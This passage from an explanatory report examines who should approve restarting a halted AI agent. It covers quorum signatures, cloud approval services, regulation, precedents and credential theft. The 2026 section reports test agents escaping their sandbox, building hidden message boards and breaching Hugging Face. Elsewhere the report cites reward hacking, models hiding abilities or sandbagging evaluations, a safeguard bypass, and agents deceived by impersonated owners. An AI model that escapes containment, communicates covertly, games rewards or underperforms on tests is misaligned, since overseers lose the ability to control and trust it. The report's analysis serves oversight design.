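In the July version of EP-QUORUM, Schrock tried to prove the order in which approvers signed by having each one sign a fingerprint of the text the previous approver had to sign. Schrock concluded that nobody could reorder or backdate the approvals. But the fingerprint didn't cover the previous approver's signature, so software can prepare all the texts before anyone signs. The owner could sign an hour before the engineer, and the result would still look as if the engineer had signed first.

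Version 04, published in September, repairs this by adding the previous signature to what the next approver signs. If S is the previous approver's completed approval, including the signature, the next approver signs a record containing

link(S) = SHA-256(D ‖ JCS(S))

JCS puts the approval into a standard form, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 calculates the fingerprint. D is a fixed label that keeps these fingerprints separate from those made for other purposes. Nobody can calculate the link until the previous approver has signed, so the owner's signature has to come after the engineer's. Approvals made under the old method can't be converted, so anyone who needs proof of their order must collect new signatures.

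The repair doesn't establish when either person signed, or whether the owner read the engineer's approval before adding another.

### What passing the test does not prove

Schrock acknowledges that the test can't detect approvers who collude or a criminal who threatens all of them at once, and that it doesn't show that anyone understood the request. The software that presents the request could also show each approver a different description while every signature remained valid. Schrock recommends showing later approvers what earlier ones decided, which would make honest disagreements easier to notice but would still depend on that software.

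The evidence for the test is limited. Three programs that run the checks, written in JavaScript, Python and Go, have to agree on a published set of cases. The same team maintains all three in one repository, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three. An earlier formal analysis covered only a fixed two-of-two quorum, and no formal proof covers the repaired ordering rule. The July version lacked a property it was said to have, so a company should want an independent review before relying on the new version.

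Schrock also warns against confusing a quorum with a divided secret. A company could split the password that clears a halt into three pieces, any two of which would reconstruct it. Reconstructing the password would not show that two people had reviewed the restart, because one person might have collected both pieces. Schemes that require separate signatures can also fail, as thefts from multi-signature cryptocurrency wallets have shown.

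Schrock limits quorums to rare actions with serious consequences, partly because people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Restarts of the payments agent would qualify if halts are rare. If the automatic rule halts the agent every week over harmless invoices, the company should fix the rule before asking three people to respond to each halt.

### Multi-party approval in cloud services

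Several large cloud companies already sell multi-party approval for their customers' administrators, but none of the three services below covers restarting a halted agent.

| Service | Approvals needed | Time to approve | After approval | Covers agent restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A set number from a named team | 24 hours | The operation runs automatically | No |
| Google Workspace | One other administrator | 3 days | The setting changes automatically | No |
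| Snowflake | Two by default | 3 days by default | The requester must run the same command again within 3 days | No |

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations that Amazon Web Services protects, including one that is close to a restart. If a company suspects that an attacker has taken over its main account, a team of trusted people can approve access to its backups from a separate recovery account. The approvers are deciding how to resume after an incident, although they are approving access to stored data. In April, AWS (2026) added the import of root certificates, which determine what other keys a payment system will trust. Importing them can now require two or more approvers, even if the requester already has permission. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must run without delay.

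Google introduced its version of multi-party approval in 2024 for changes to security settings such as two-step login. In December 2025, it extended the feature to exports from Vault, its tool for retaining and searching company records (Google, 2025). *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* explains that the second administrator sees both the current setting and the proposed one. This works well for an on/off setting, but it would be less informative for an agent, because "halted" and "running" don't show whether the fault is still there.

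Snowflake, which sells a data storage and analysis platform, released its multi-party approval feature in August, according to its *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026). The feature can require approval for changes to the guardrails on the company's Cortex AI service. This is the protected operation most closely related to AI, but loosening a guardrail isn't the same as restarting an agent.

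The services differ in when they carry out an approved operation, which would matter for restarts. AWS and Google carry it out as soon as enough people approve, so clearing a halt and restarting the agent would happen together. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes a separate step in which the requester must run the exact command again. This leaves a period when the halt has been cleared but the agent has not restarted. Three days would be too long for that period, though, because the agent's software and the messages waiting for it could change in the meantime.

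Snowflake and Schrock also differ in how they treat requesters and objectors. By default, a Snowflake requester who is on the list of approvers counts towards the quorum, so a rule requiring two approvals needs only one other person. Schrock's rule excludes the requester. A single rejection ends the request in Snowflake, whereas Schrock keeps a signed record of the refusal and leaves its weight up to the service. For a halted payments agent, it is safer to let one rejection end the request, because an approver who objects may have seen something that the others missed.

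An attacker who can't satisfy an approval rule may try to change it. AWS requires the existing team to approve changes to its own membership (*Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*), and Snowflake requires approval for changes to the approval policy. Google's list of protected settings doesn't include the approval requirement, which a top-level administrator can switch off. Since February, AWS (2026) has also emailed approvers a one-time code to stop administrators who can reset an approver's login from voting in that person's place. A company that builds a quorum for restarts would need the same precautions. Otherwise, an administrator could remove the finance director from the list of approvers and approve the restart with a colleague.

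### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the most important users could be exempt.

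The article's requirement that people verify a match separately is worth copying, although the article doesn't cover the payments agent and doesn't regulate restarts even for the systems it does cover. Two approvers offer more protection if each opens the transfer records than if one opens them and the other relies on the first.

### Approving a restart and approving a transaction

Two people who check a face match look at the same pictures and answer the same question. Similarly, a transfer request contains everything to be approved, and the finance director can compare the amount and account number with an invoice.

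A request to restart the payments agent might contain only the agent's name. Approvers would then have to find out for themselves why it sent the strange transfers and whether anybody has removed the cause. They would also be approving more than one action, because the agent will keep making payments until somebody halts it again. If Schrock's software fingerprinted only the instruction to restart the agent, the request would look much the same whether or not the fault was still there. All ten checks could pass without recording the agent's condition when the approvers signed.

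One approver may not know enough to judge whether the agent is safe to restart. The owner may know that a new supplier is genuine, while a security engineer knows that the old password no longer works and a developer knows that the agent won't repeat completed transfers when it resumes. A company could ask each of them to approve only the part they understand. Group lockout works like this, since each worker removes their own padlock to confirm only that they have finished work.

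When three approvers each answer a different question, a thief still needs all three people's credentials, but only one person checks each fact. If the owner is wrong about the supplier, the engineer's approval of the password change won't correct the mistake. To guard against honest errors as well as theft, a company needs at least two people to examine the same evidence, and it may have only one who understands it.

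### What a restart approval should specify

An empty request can be remedied by attaching the approval to a description of the agent and the conditions under which it may run. The table applies this to the payments agent, with invented figures.

| Part of the approval | Entry for the payments agent | What ends the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The 2 a.m. halt, identified by its incident number | Another halt |
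| Agent version | The versions of the model, instructions, tools and software | A change to any of them |
| Permissions | Only suppliers approved before the halt, up to $20,000 a day, with a new password | Any widening of the permissions |
| Cause found | A forged email led the agent to change suppliers' account numbers; staff have restored them | Evidence of a different cause |
| Waiting actions | Three transfers to release and eleven to cancel | A change to the queue |
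| Time limit | Restart within 30 minutes and run until 6 p.m. | The end of either period |

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a similar record for starting an agent. The user signs a statement of what the agent may do and for how long, along with a fingerprint of its instructions and a commitment to the state of its model. Before the agent takes control, the signed record goes into a log that nobody can rewrite. The protocol relies on one user's key, so a company that prefers to give one owner sole authority could also use a detailed approval. For a restart, the record also needs to identify the halt and its cause.

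The agent's version should cover everything that shapes its behaviour, since a changed instruction can matter as much as a new model. Suppose the owner approves the restart at 5 a.m. and an engineer installs another fix at 5:10. Just before the agent starts, the control system should compare it with the approved description and block the restart because they differ. The owner then has to approve the new version, which is inconvenient but prevents anyone from restarting software that no approver has seen. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the company also needs the vendor to offer a fixed version, because otherwise the model could change while keeping the same name.

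Permissions are the most useful entry when the cause is uncertain, because they limit the loss if the approvers are wrong. In the earlier example, with $200,000 at risk, an early restart made sense only if the chance of a remaining fault was below 1%. If the restarted agent can lose at most $20,000 before the morning inspection, the threshold rises to 10% (the $2,000 cost of waiting divided by $20,000). This assumes that the limited agent can still pay the urgent invoices and that the limit holds. Terminal 3 already restricts its payroll agent this way for each monthly run.

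Software can confirm that all the approvers signed the same explanation for the halt, but not that the explanation is true. The restart form should therefore allow "cause not found" as an answer. If it doesn't, staff under pressure to resume payments by 9 a.m. will be tempted to enter their best guess as a finding. Approvers who accept an unknown cause can ask in return that the agent restart with tighter permissions and a shorter run.

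A restart approval needs two time limits because it can go out of date both before and after the restart. Before the restart, new invoices can join the queue or somebody can change a setting, so the approval should expire soon after the inspection. After the restart, the agent will meet situations that nobody considered at 5 a.m., so a limit on the run makes somebody look again. Each approval should also clear only one halt, so if the agent halts again at 7 a.m., restarting it should require new signatures.

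Even a full description leaves out much of what the agent will respond to. The forged email may still be in its inbox, or the sender may try again with a better forgery. Approvers can't examine messages that haven't arrived, so approving a restart always means accepting some actions without seeing them. The largest actions can require separate approval, so the company's two-signature rule for large transfers should still apply after the restart, however many people approved it.

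## The case for evidence conditions and outside certification

The owner of the payments agent, the finance director and the head of security all work for the company that benefits when the agent runs. On a third view of restarts, this makes them the wrong people to decide, however many of them sign. An agent should restart only when specified evidence shows that the danger has passed and someone independent of the company has certified that evidence.

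A company could adopt evidence conditions without an outside certifier by writing down in advance which tests the payments agent must pass after a halt and letting the owner judge the results. The precedents and the events of 2026 support evidence conditions more strongly than they support outside certification.

### Pressure to restart

A halt visibly costs money. By 9 a.m. suppliers are calling the finance department, and the owner's manager wants to know when payments will resume. A mistaken restart does harm only if the fault is still there, so an owner who gives in to the manager will often face no consequences. Two more approvers who report to the same manager will feel the same pressure.

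People also carry on when profit has little to do with it. Airlines require pilots to abandon an unstable approach and try again, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they do so only about 3% of the time. Familiarity can mislead people too. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms and attributed them to a long-standing problem with condensation in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The owner of an agent that often halts over harmless invoices could make the same mistake.

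The case for outside certification is strongest when a mistake would hurt people outside the company. If the payments agent sends money to thieves, the company bears most of the loss, so it has good reason to check carefully. But when an airline returns a grounded aircraft to service, the passengers bear much of the risk.

### What Perez proposes

Perez analyses any power to stop a system along four dimensions:

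- Technical affordances are the ways in which people can stop the system, and the harm that stopping it might do.
- Interruption authority is the right to stop it.
- Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop.
- Epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts in the decision.

The proposals for one owner or several approvers deal mainly with who has the authority to restart the payments agent. They leave open what evidence should be enough to restart it, and whether a warning from a supplier or the bank should count.

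Perez's survey includes seven instruments with binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Most target a service or its use, and only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean law cover systems in operation. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, Vietnamese agencies can require a company to suspend, recall or reassess a system, and the reassessment could become a test for restarting it.

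A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, came closer to a restart rule. It would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The bill specified both a condition and a decision-maker, but it defined the moderator as an employee or agent of the chatbot's operator.

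Perez argues that because the developer usually knows most about an AI system and has a financial interest in running it, outside evaluators should have an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. Perez also proposes that a public agency should be able to order infrastructure companies, such as those that host models, to interrupt an agent's activity when serious harm is imminent. In each order, the agency would give its reasons, name the conditions for resuming and specify who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

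The expiry rule can undermine the conditions. Suppose an order lasts 14 days and requires a named laboratory to certify a repair. If the laboratory has certified nothing by day 15 and the agency has not made a fresh case for renewal, the order lapses and the company may restart without the certificate. Expiry protects companies against an order that officials have forgotten or are using vindictively, but a rule meant mainly to prevent unsafe restarts would keep the halt in force until the company produced the evidence.

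Perez doesn't specify that the certifier must be independent of the company, and leaves open whether compulsory certification is feasible or desirable.

### Chemical plants and railways

American chemical plants start up under written evidence conditions, but the company that runs the plant checks them itself. OSHA's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown. It also requires a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified plant. The review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, and operators have completed their training. At a new plant, the company must also have dealt with the recommendations of the hazard analysis.

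A similar rule for agents would apply when staff had changed something. If they repaired the payments agent by rewriting its instructions, they would review the new version before it handled money. A restart after a false alarm, with nothing changed, would need only the ordinary procedure.

Companies can skip their own safety reviews. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people while staff were starting up a unit after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP's rules called for a pre-startup safety review, which staff had not carried out. An outside certifier might have missed some faults in the unit, but would have noticed that the review had not been done.

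On a railway, the driver can stop a train but needs a signal to restart it. Signals allow only one train at a time onto each stretch of line, and the signaller knows about trains that the driver can't see. The owner of an agent that works with other companies' systems has a similarly limited view. For example, the owner can inspect the agent, but not the supplier's computer that sent it a suspicious invoice.

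The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book also required a driver who had stopped for a warning charge to proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A restart rule can likewise treat missing evidence as a danger signal. The railway precedent supports giving the restart decision to someone with a wider view than the person running the machine. It doesn't require an outside certifier, because the signaller and the driver could both work for the same railway.

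### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers the closest precedent for requiring both evidence and an outside certifier. After two fatal crashes, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and Europe's regulator followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The aircraft's flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Perez explains that the flaw also involved how pilots interacted with the software and how the aircraft had been certified, so returning it to service took new software, new training and a new regulatory review.

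Boeing had predicted approval by the end of 2019, but that December the FAA told the company that its timetable was unrealistic. Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, signed the order lifting the ban on 18 November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. A named official outside the manufacturer made the decision, using published conditions and no fixed date.

The FAA was not fully independent in judging the MAX, because it had approved the original design and delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. When the aircraft returned to service, the FAA took back responsibility for issuing an airworthiness certificate for each newly built MAX. Other regulators made their own decisions, and Europe's cleared the aircraft in January 2021 and China's in December 2021. The choice of certifier could therefore change the length of a halt by a year, even for the same aircraft.

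The FAA's earlier grounding of the Boeing 787 shows that a safe restart doesn't always require knowing the cause. The FAA grounded the aircraft after two battery incidents in January 2013 and let it fly again once airlines had modified the battery system, although investigators had not yet established what started the failures. In case a battery failed again, the new design enclosed it in a steel box that vented smoke and gases outside the aircraft. A daily limit on the payments agent would similarly contain the damage if the agent failed again.

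### Restarts at AI companies in 2026

AI companies stopped and restarted several of their own systems in 2026. OpenAI described its pauses in two August 2026 publications, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Perez details the stops at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

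| What stopped | Dates in 2026 | Reported condition for resuming | Who approved the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests | Service outage from 4 July; agents active again by 8 July | Staff closed a known security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused in July; some still paused on 26 August | Staff reviewed each workload under new security controls | Nobody named |
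| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | A two-week pause, reported on 18 August | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Evidence of safe behaviour from smaller runs | Not restarted by then |
| Anthropic's production reinforcement learning environments | Frozen in April | None given by Perez | Nobody named |
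| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June; back worldwide on 1 July | A filter that blocked a demonstrated way round the safeguards | The US government and Anthropic; no official named |

OpenAI's restart of its agent tests in early July went badly wrong. The tests measured how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. They had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, a shared service for installing software, which they also used to leave each other messages. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. After the security team made repairs, the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

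OpenAI acknowledges that it did not understand the message board's significance when it resumed the tests. One of its teams had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know this. A quorum of those leaders would presumably have approved the restart too, and an outside certifier who saw only their incident file might have done the same. Staff would have had a better chance of catching the problem if they had been required to explain what overloaded the service and search earlier incident reports for similar behaviour before restarting. The episode is good evidence for requiring an explanation before a restart, but weaker evidence for outside certification, because people inside OpenAI already had the crucial information.

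After the breach, OpenAI imposed stricter conditions, restoring a limited way for models to run code and then considering each workload separately. It tightened the rules again on 7 August, when it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August some Astra training had met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI wrote the standard and decided which workloads met it.

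When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. The rule doesn't cover what evidence should end the pause. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but hasn't yet stated them.

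Anthropic disclosed its April freeze only on 31 August, when it also disclosed that it had rolled back some of its Mythos Preview model's training in February. It had found reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards through shortcuts its developers did not intend. The public could not assess either decision at the time.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The US government had a say in the return of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that diverted questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

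The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The government validated the fix, and access returned in stages until the worldwide release on 1 July.

This took 19 days, much less than the 737 MAX took, and followed a sensible order of repair, outside check and gradual return. But the government never published its directive or disclosed a specific national security finding. Outsiders can't tell whether it set the conditions for return at the start or arrived at them later, or which official decided that Anthropic had met them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in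 technical facts".

### The AI Kill Switch Act and rival bills

A bill in Congress would create a legal process for stopping the most powerful AI systems, but not for restarting them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require companies to maintain a means of shutting down systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the companies offer those systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

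The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and keep the order proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify the stop, for example by audit or on-site inspection.

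A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March. The company must petition by 3 March and can go to court until 30 April. On 20 March its engineers find the fault and repair it. The bill gives the company no procedure for presenting the repair and asking the Secretary to lift the order. A court would probably consider whether the order was justified when the Secretary issued it, rather than whether the system is safe now. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but the bill sets no test or deadline for doing so and names no certifier. If the company restarted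 the system without permission, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The missing procedure would be simple to add. The bill already provides for inspectors to verify that a system has stopped, and another clause could have them verify the repair. That clause would also need to state what evidence they should look for and how soon they must answer.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The article notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

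*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a regulator with the expertise to approve releases could also assess restarts. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and these organisations could certify restarts.

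### Suspension under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to stop a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the company that uses it. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build the system so that a human overseer can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26(5), if the company using the system has reason to consider that following the provider's instructions may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the public authority that supervises the market.

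With no condition for resuming, a company that suspended its use of a system on Monday could apparently resume on Tuesday on its own judgement. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions and the user decides whether there is a risk, so both judgements rest with companies that have an interest in the system. The market authority has more control over systems that break the Act's rules. It can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall one, and can restrict the system if the company doesn't act.

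These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### Delay, expertise and politics

An outside certifier can keep a safe system stopped for too long. A regulator who approves a bad restart gets the blame, while an unnecessary delay mostly hurts the company and its customers. Regulators therefore have reason to be too cautious, just as owners have reason to restart too soon.

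A broad halt can be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. Evidence conditions could have reduced the damage by letting each rig resume once its operator had shown that it was safe.

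Regulators may also lack the knowledge to certify an AI system. Perez writes that they are only beginning to develop the ability to evaluate models and still rely on developers' accounts. OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach. Outsiders with enough access can evidently produce useful findings, but an investigation that long would be far too slow for most halts.

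The number of possible certifiers is growing. From 2027, Connecticut will run a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models, although companies don't have to take part. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is less independent than a regulator, and may hesitate to keep a client's most profitable model switched off.

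A system under examination can mislead even an independent expert. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and one in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability until it received a password. Anthropic's safety policy warns that future AI systems might do much of the research behind their own risk assessments while being able to obscure evidence. The policy calls for very high standards of evidence, but Perez considers this a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence. Certifiers, like owners, need records that the system could not have altered.

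Control over restarts also lets governments pressure companies. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed a new model under protest at the US government's request, although it had no legal duty to do so. An official who can keep a product off the market without publishing reasons could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. Published conditions and prompt court review make this harder. Politics could also make a certifier too lenient. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports, and officials who share that view may require little evidence before letting a system run again.

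### An ordinary company's agent

Most of these arrangements would not apply to the payments agent. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover its owner's company, which doesn't sell a powerful model, and paying suppliers is not among the EU Act's high-risk uses. No regulator has staff available at 2 a.m. to assess one company's invoices. The FAA could approve a single set of repairs for every 737 MAX, but a certifier would have to assess each company's agent separately because their tools, instructions and permissions differ.

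An outsider may still be useful for part of the decision. The company's bank could confirm that it has blocked the suspicious accounts, and the agent's vendor could confirm that a software fault is gone. An internal auditor who doesn't report to the finance department could check the rest. They aren't fully independent, but none of them reports to a manager who is waiting for the payments to go out.

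Evidence conditions suit an ordinary company better than outside certification because its own staff can write them before anything goes wrong. Suppose the company requires the agent to process 300 past invoices correctly, with real payments switched off, before it may restart. If each invoice is an independent trial, an agent that still mishandled one in a hundred would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The owner could run this test before 9 a.m. and show an impatient manager the result, which is firmer evidence than a personal judgement. But the test would cover only the kinds of invoice in the sample, so the company should include forged ones and add new examples after each halt.

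## Stolen credentials and impersonated owners

Running 300 old invoices through the payments agent can show whether it works, but not who is asking to restart it. The software that clears a halt identifies the owner only by a credential, such as a password, a device, a cryptographic key or a logged-in session, and accepts anyone who presents it. If someone else gains use of the credential, which is called a credential compromise, the software will record that person's decision as the owner's.

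An impostor may not need the credential if staff will act on a phone call. At 3 a.m., the night-shift engineer, with an administrator password, might clear the halt because a convincing caller says the new supplier is genuine. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found that people could also fool agents by impersonating the agents' owners. The agent should therefore play no part in judging whether a restart request is real.

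### What an attacker could want

If one owner has sole authority to restart the agent, a thief who steals that owner's credential can restart it too. Whoever arranged the 2 a.m. transfers wants the remaining ones to go out, and could release them this way. The thief can also read and answer the owner's alerts, so colleagues may believe that the owner has looked into the problem.

Another attacker may want to keep the agent halted, for example to extort money from the company before letting it pay wages. With the owner's credential, the attacker could change the password to lock the owner out, or reject every restart request. Halting the agent again after each restart would be even easier, because an ordinary employee's login would be enough if the company lets almost anyone stop the agent. Keeping the agent halted usually does less damage than a malicious restart, at least on the first day.

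Sometimes an agent is halted because the owner's credential may have been stolen. Suppose the log shows that the owner's account approved a new supplier at 1:50 a.m. from a computer the owner has never used. The agent may not be at fault, since it paid accounts that somebody with the owner's credential had approved. That credential can't be allowed to clear the halt, because the person using it may be the thief.

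A rule that makes a malicious restart harder can also make it easier for an attacker to keep the agent halted. If one rejection ends a restart request, as in Snowflake's system, someone who steals one approver's login can block a legitimate restart. The company can limit the damage by phoning the approver whose login was used to reject the request. If that approver knows nothing about the rejection, staff should treat the login as stolen and start a new request that excludes it.

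### Replacing the owner's key

Suppose the owner wakes at 4 a.m., denies having approved the new supplier and wants to sort out the payments. Before the owner can clear anything, someone has to confirm that the caller is the owner, cancel the old key and register a new one.

Whoever registers the owner's new key, perhaps an IT administrator, shares restart authority. If the administrator won't register it, the agent stays halted whatever the owner decides. The administrator could also register a key for an impostor, by mistake or for money. The impostor could then restart the agent without the owner's approval, and the record would carry the owner's name. A scheme with one owner therefore needs a second party, even if the company's policy names only the owner.

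An owner with sole authority could keep a spare key in a safe and use it to cancel the everyday key if that is stolen. This works only if the everyday key can't cancel the spare, since otherwise the thief could do so first. A spare key handles a lost or stolen device well, but it doesn't help if the thief has both keys or if the security team suspects that the person holding the spare isn't the owner. Someone other than the owner still has to decide when that suspicion has been resolved.

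Even a freelancer with a personal agent usually depends on a second party, because the freelancer's email or cloud provider decides how to verify a customer who has lost access. A thief who persuades the provider's support staff can bypass the freelancer's own precautions.

The simplest arrangement for a larger company is to let the owner restart the agent alone after an ordinary halt, but require another person's approval when the owner's credential is in doubt. The person who replaces the key shouldn't also give that approval, because one dishonest administrator could then report the owner's key as stolen, register a new one and clear the halt. The system should also notify several people whenever anyone replaces a key, and for the first few hours the new key should clear a halt only if a second person agrees.

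### How much a quorum reduces the risk of theft

Suppose that a company names *n* approvers, any *k* of whom can restart the agent, and that a thief has probability *p* of gaining use of each person's credential during a year. If the thefts are independent, the probability that the thief gets enough credentials is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With a 2% risk per person, a thief gets the sole owner's credential 2% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, the thief needs exactly two credentials or all three:

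3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.00118, or about 0.12%

The company could instead let any one of the three restart the agent, for example to have cover at night. The thief then fails only if all three credentials stay safe, so the risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Naming backups who can each act alone nearly triples the sole owner's risk. The 5.9% figure is also the chance that a thief can keep the agent halted under a quorum in which any one rejection ends the request. (The same formula, with absence in place of theft, gives the chance that too few approvers answer the phone.)

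These calculations assume that the thefts are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that defeats several approvers at once because they share a system, a screen or a source of information. If such a failure has probability *c* and defeats everyone, the total risk becomes c + (1 − c) × P. The table uses *c* = 0.5%. All the figures are illustrative because nobody has measured these risks for people who restart agents.

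| Who can restart the agent | Risk from independent thefts | Risk with a 0.5% common-cause failure added |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| The sole owner | 2% | 2.5% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.62% |
| All three together | 0.0008% | 0.50% |

Common causes reduce the two-of-three rule's safety advantage over a sole owner from about 17 times to about four times. That is still worth having, but requiring all three people to approve lowers the risk only from 0.62% to 0.50%, and no number of extra approvers can bring it below 0.5%. If the company instead halved the common-cause risk by putting the approvers on separate systems, the risk under the two-of-three rule would fall to about 0.37%.

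The value of a quorum depends largely on how much its members share. Thefts from cryptocurrency companies are the best evidence of this, because those companies often require several signatures to move funds and outsiders can trace the stolen money on public ledgers.

### One screen for every signer: Bybit

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The money was in a multi-signature cold wallet, an account kept offline that pays out only when several people sign. Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025) quotes Bybit's explanation that the attack changed the software rules governing the wallet and masked the screen on which the signers approved the transaction. The signers gave genuine signatures to a transaction different from the one displayed.

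The thieves had tampered with a website that all the signers relied on. It belonged to Safe{Wallet}, which provides software for multi-signature accounts. The Hacker News' *Safe{Wallet} Confirms North Korean TraderTraitor Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) sets out Safe's findings:

1. On 4 February, one of Safe's developers downloaded a software project that contained malware, probably after someone had tricked them into it. The developer was one of very few staff with a high level of access.
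2. The malware let the thieves take over the developer's logged-in sessions on Amazon's cloud service. The developer had already passed the extra login checks, so the thieves didn't have to.
3. They worked at the hours the developer normally worked, to avoid attention.
4. Between 19 and 21 February, they placed malicious code on Safe's website.

Adding signers would not have helped if they all used the same website. A signer who had checked the details on an unconnected system might have caught the fraud, although Safe said that checking what a transaction will really do is one of the industry's biggest security challenges.

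The same false information could deceive every approver of a restart. If the owner, the finance director and the head of security all look at one dashboard, and a thief has changed it to show three ordinary invoices, they may all approve the restart. At least one of them should check the facts elsewhere, for example by asking the bank which transfers it has received.

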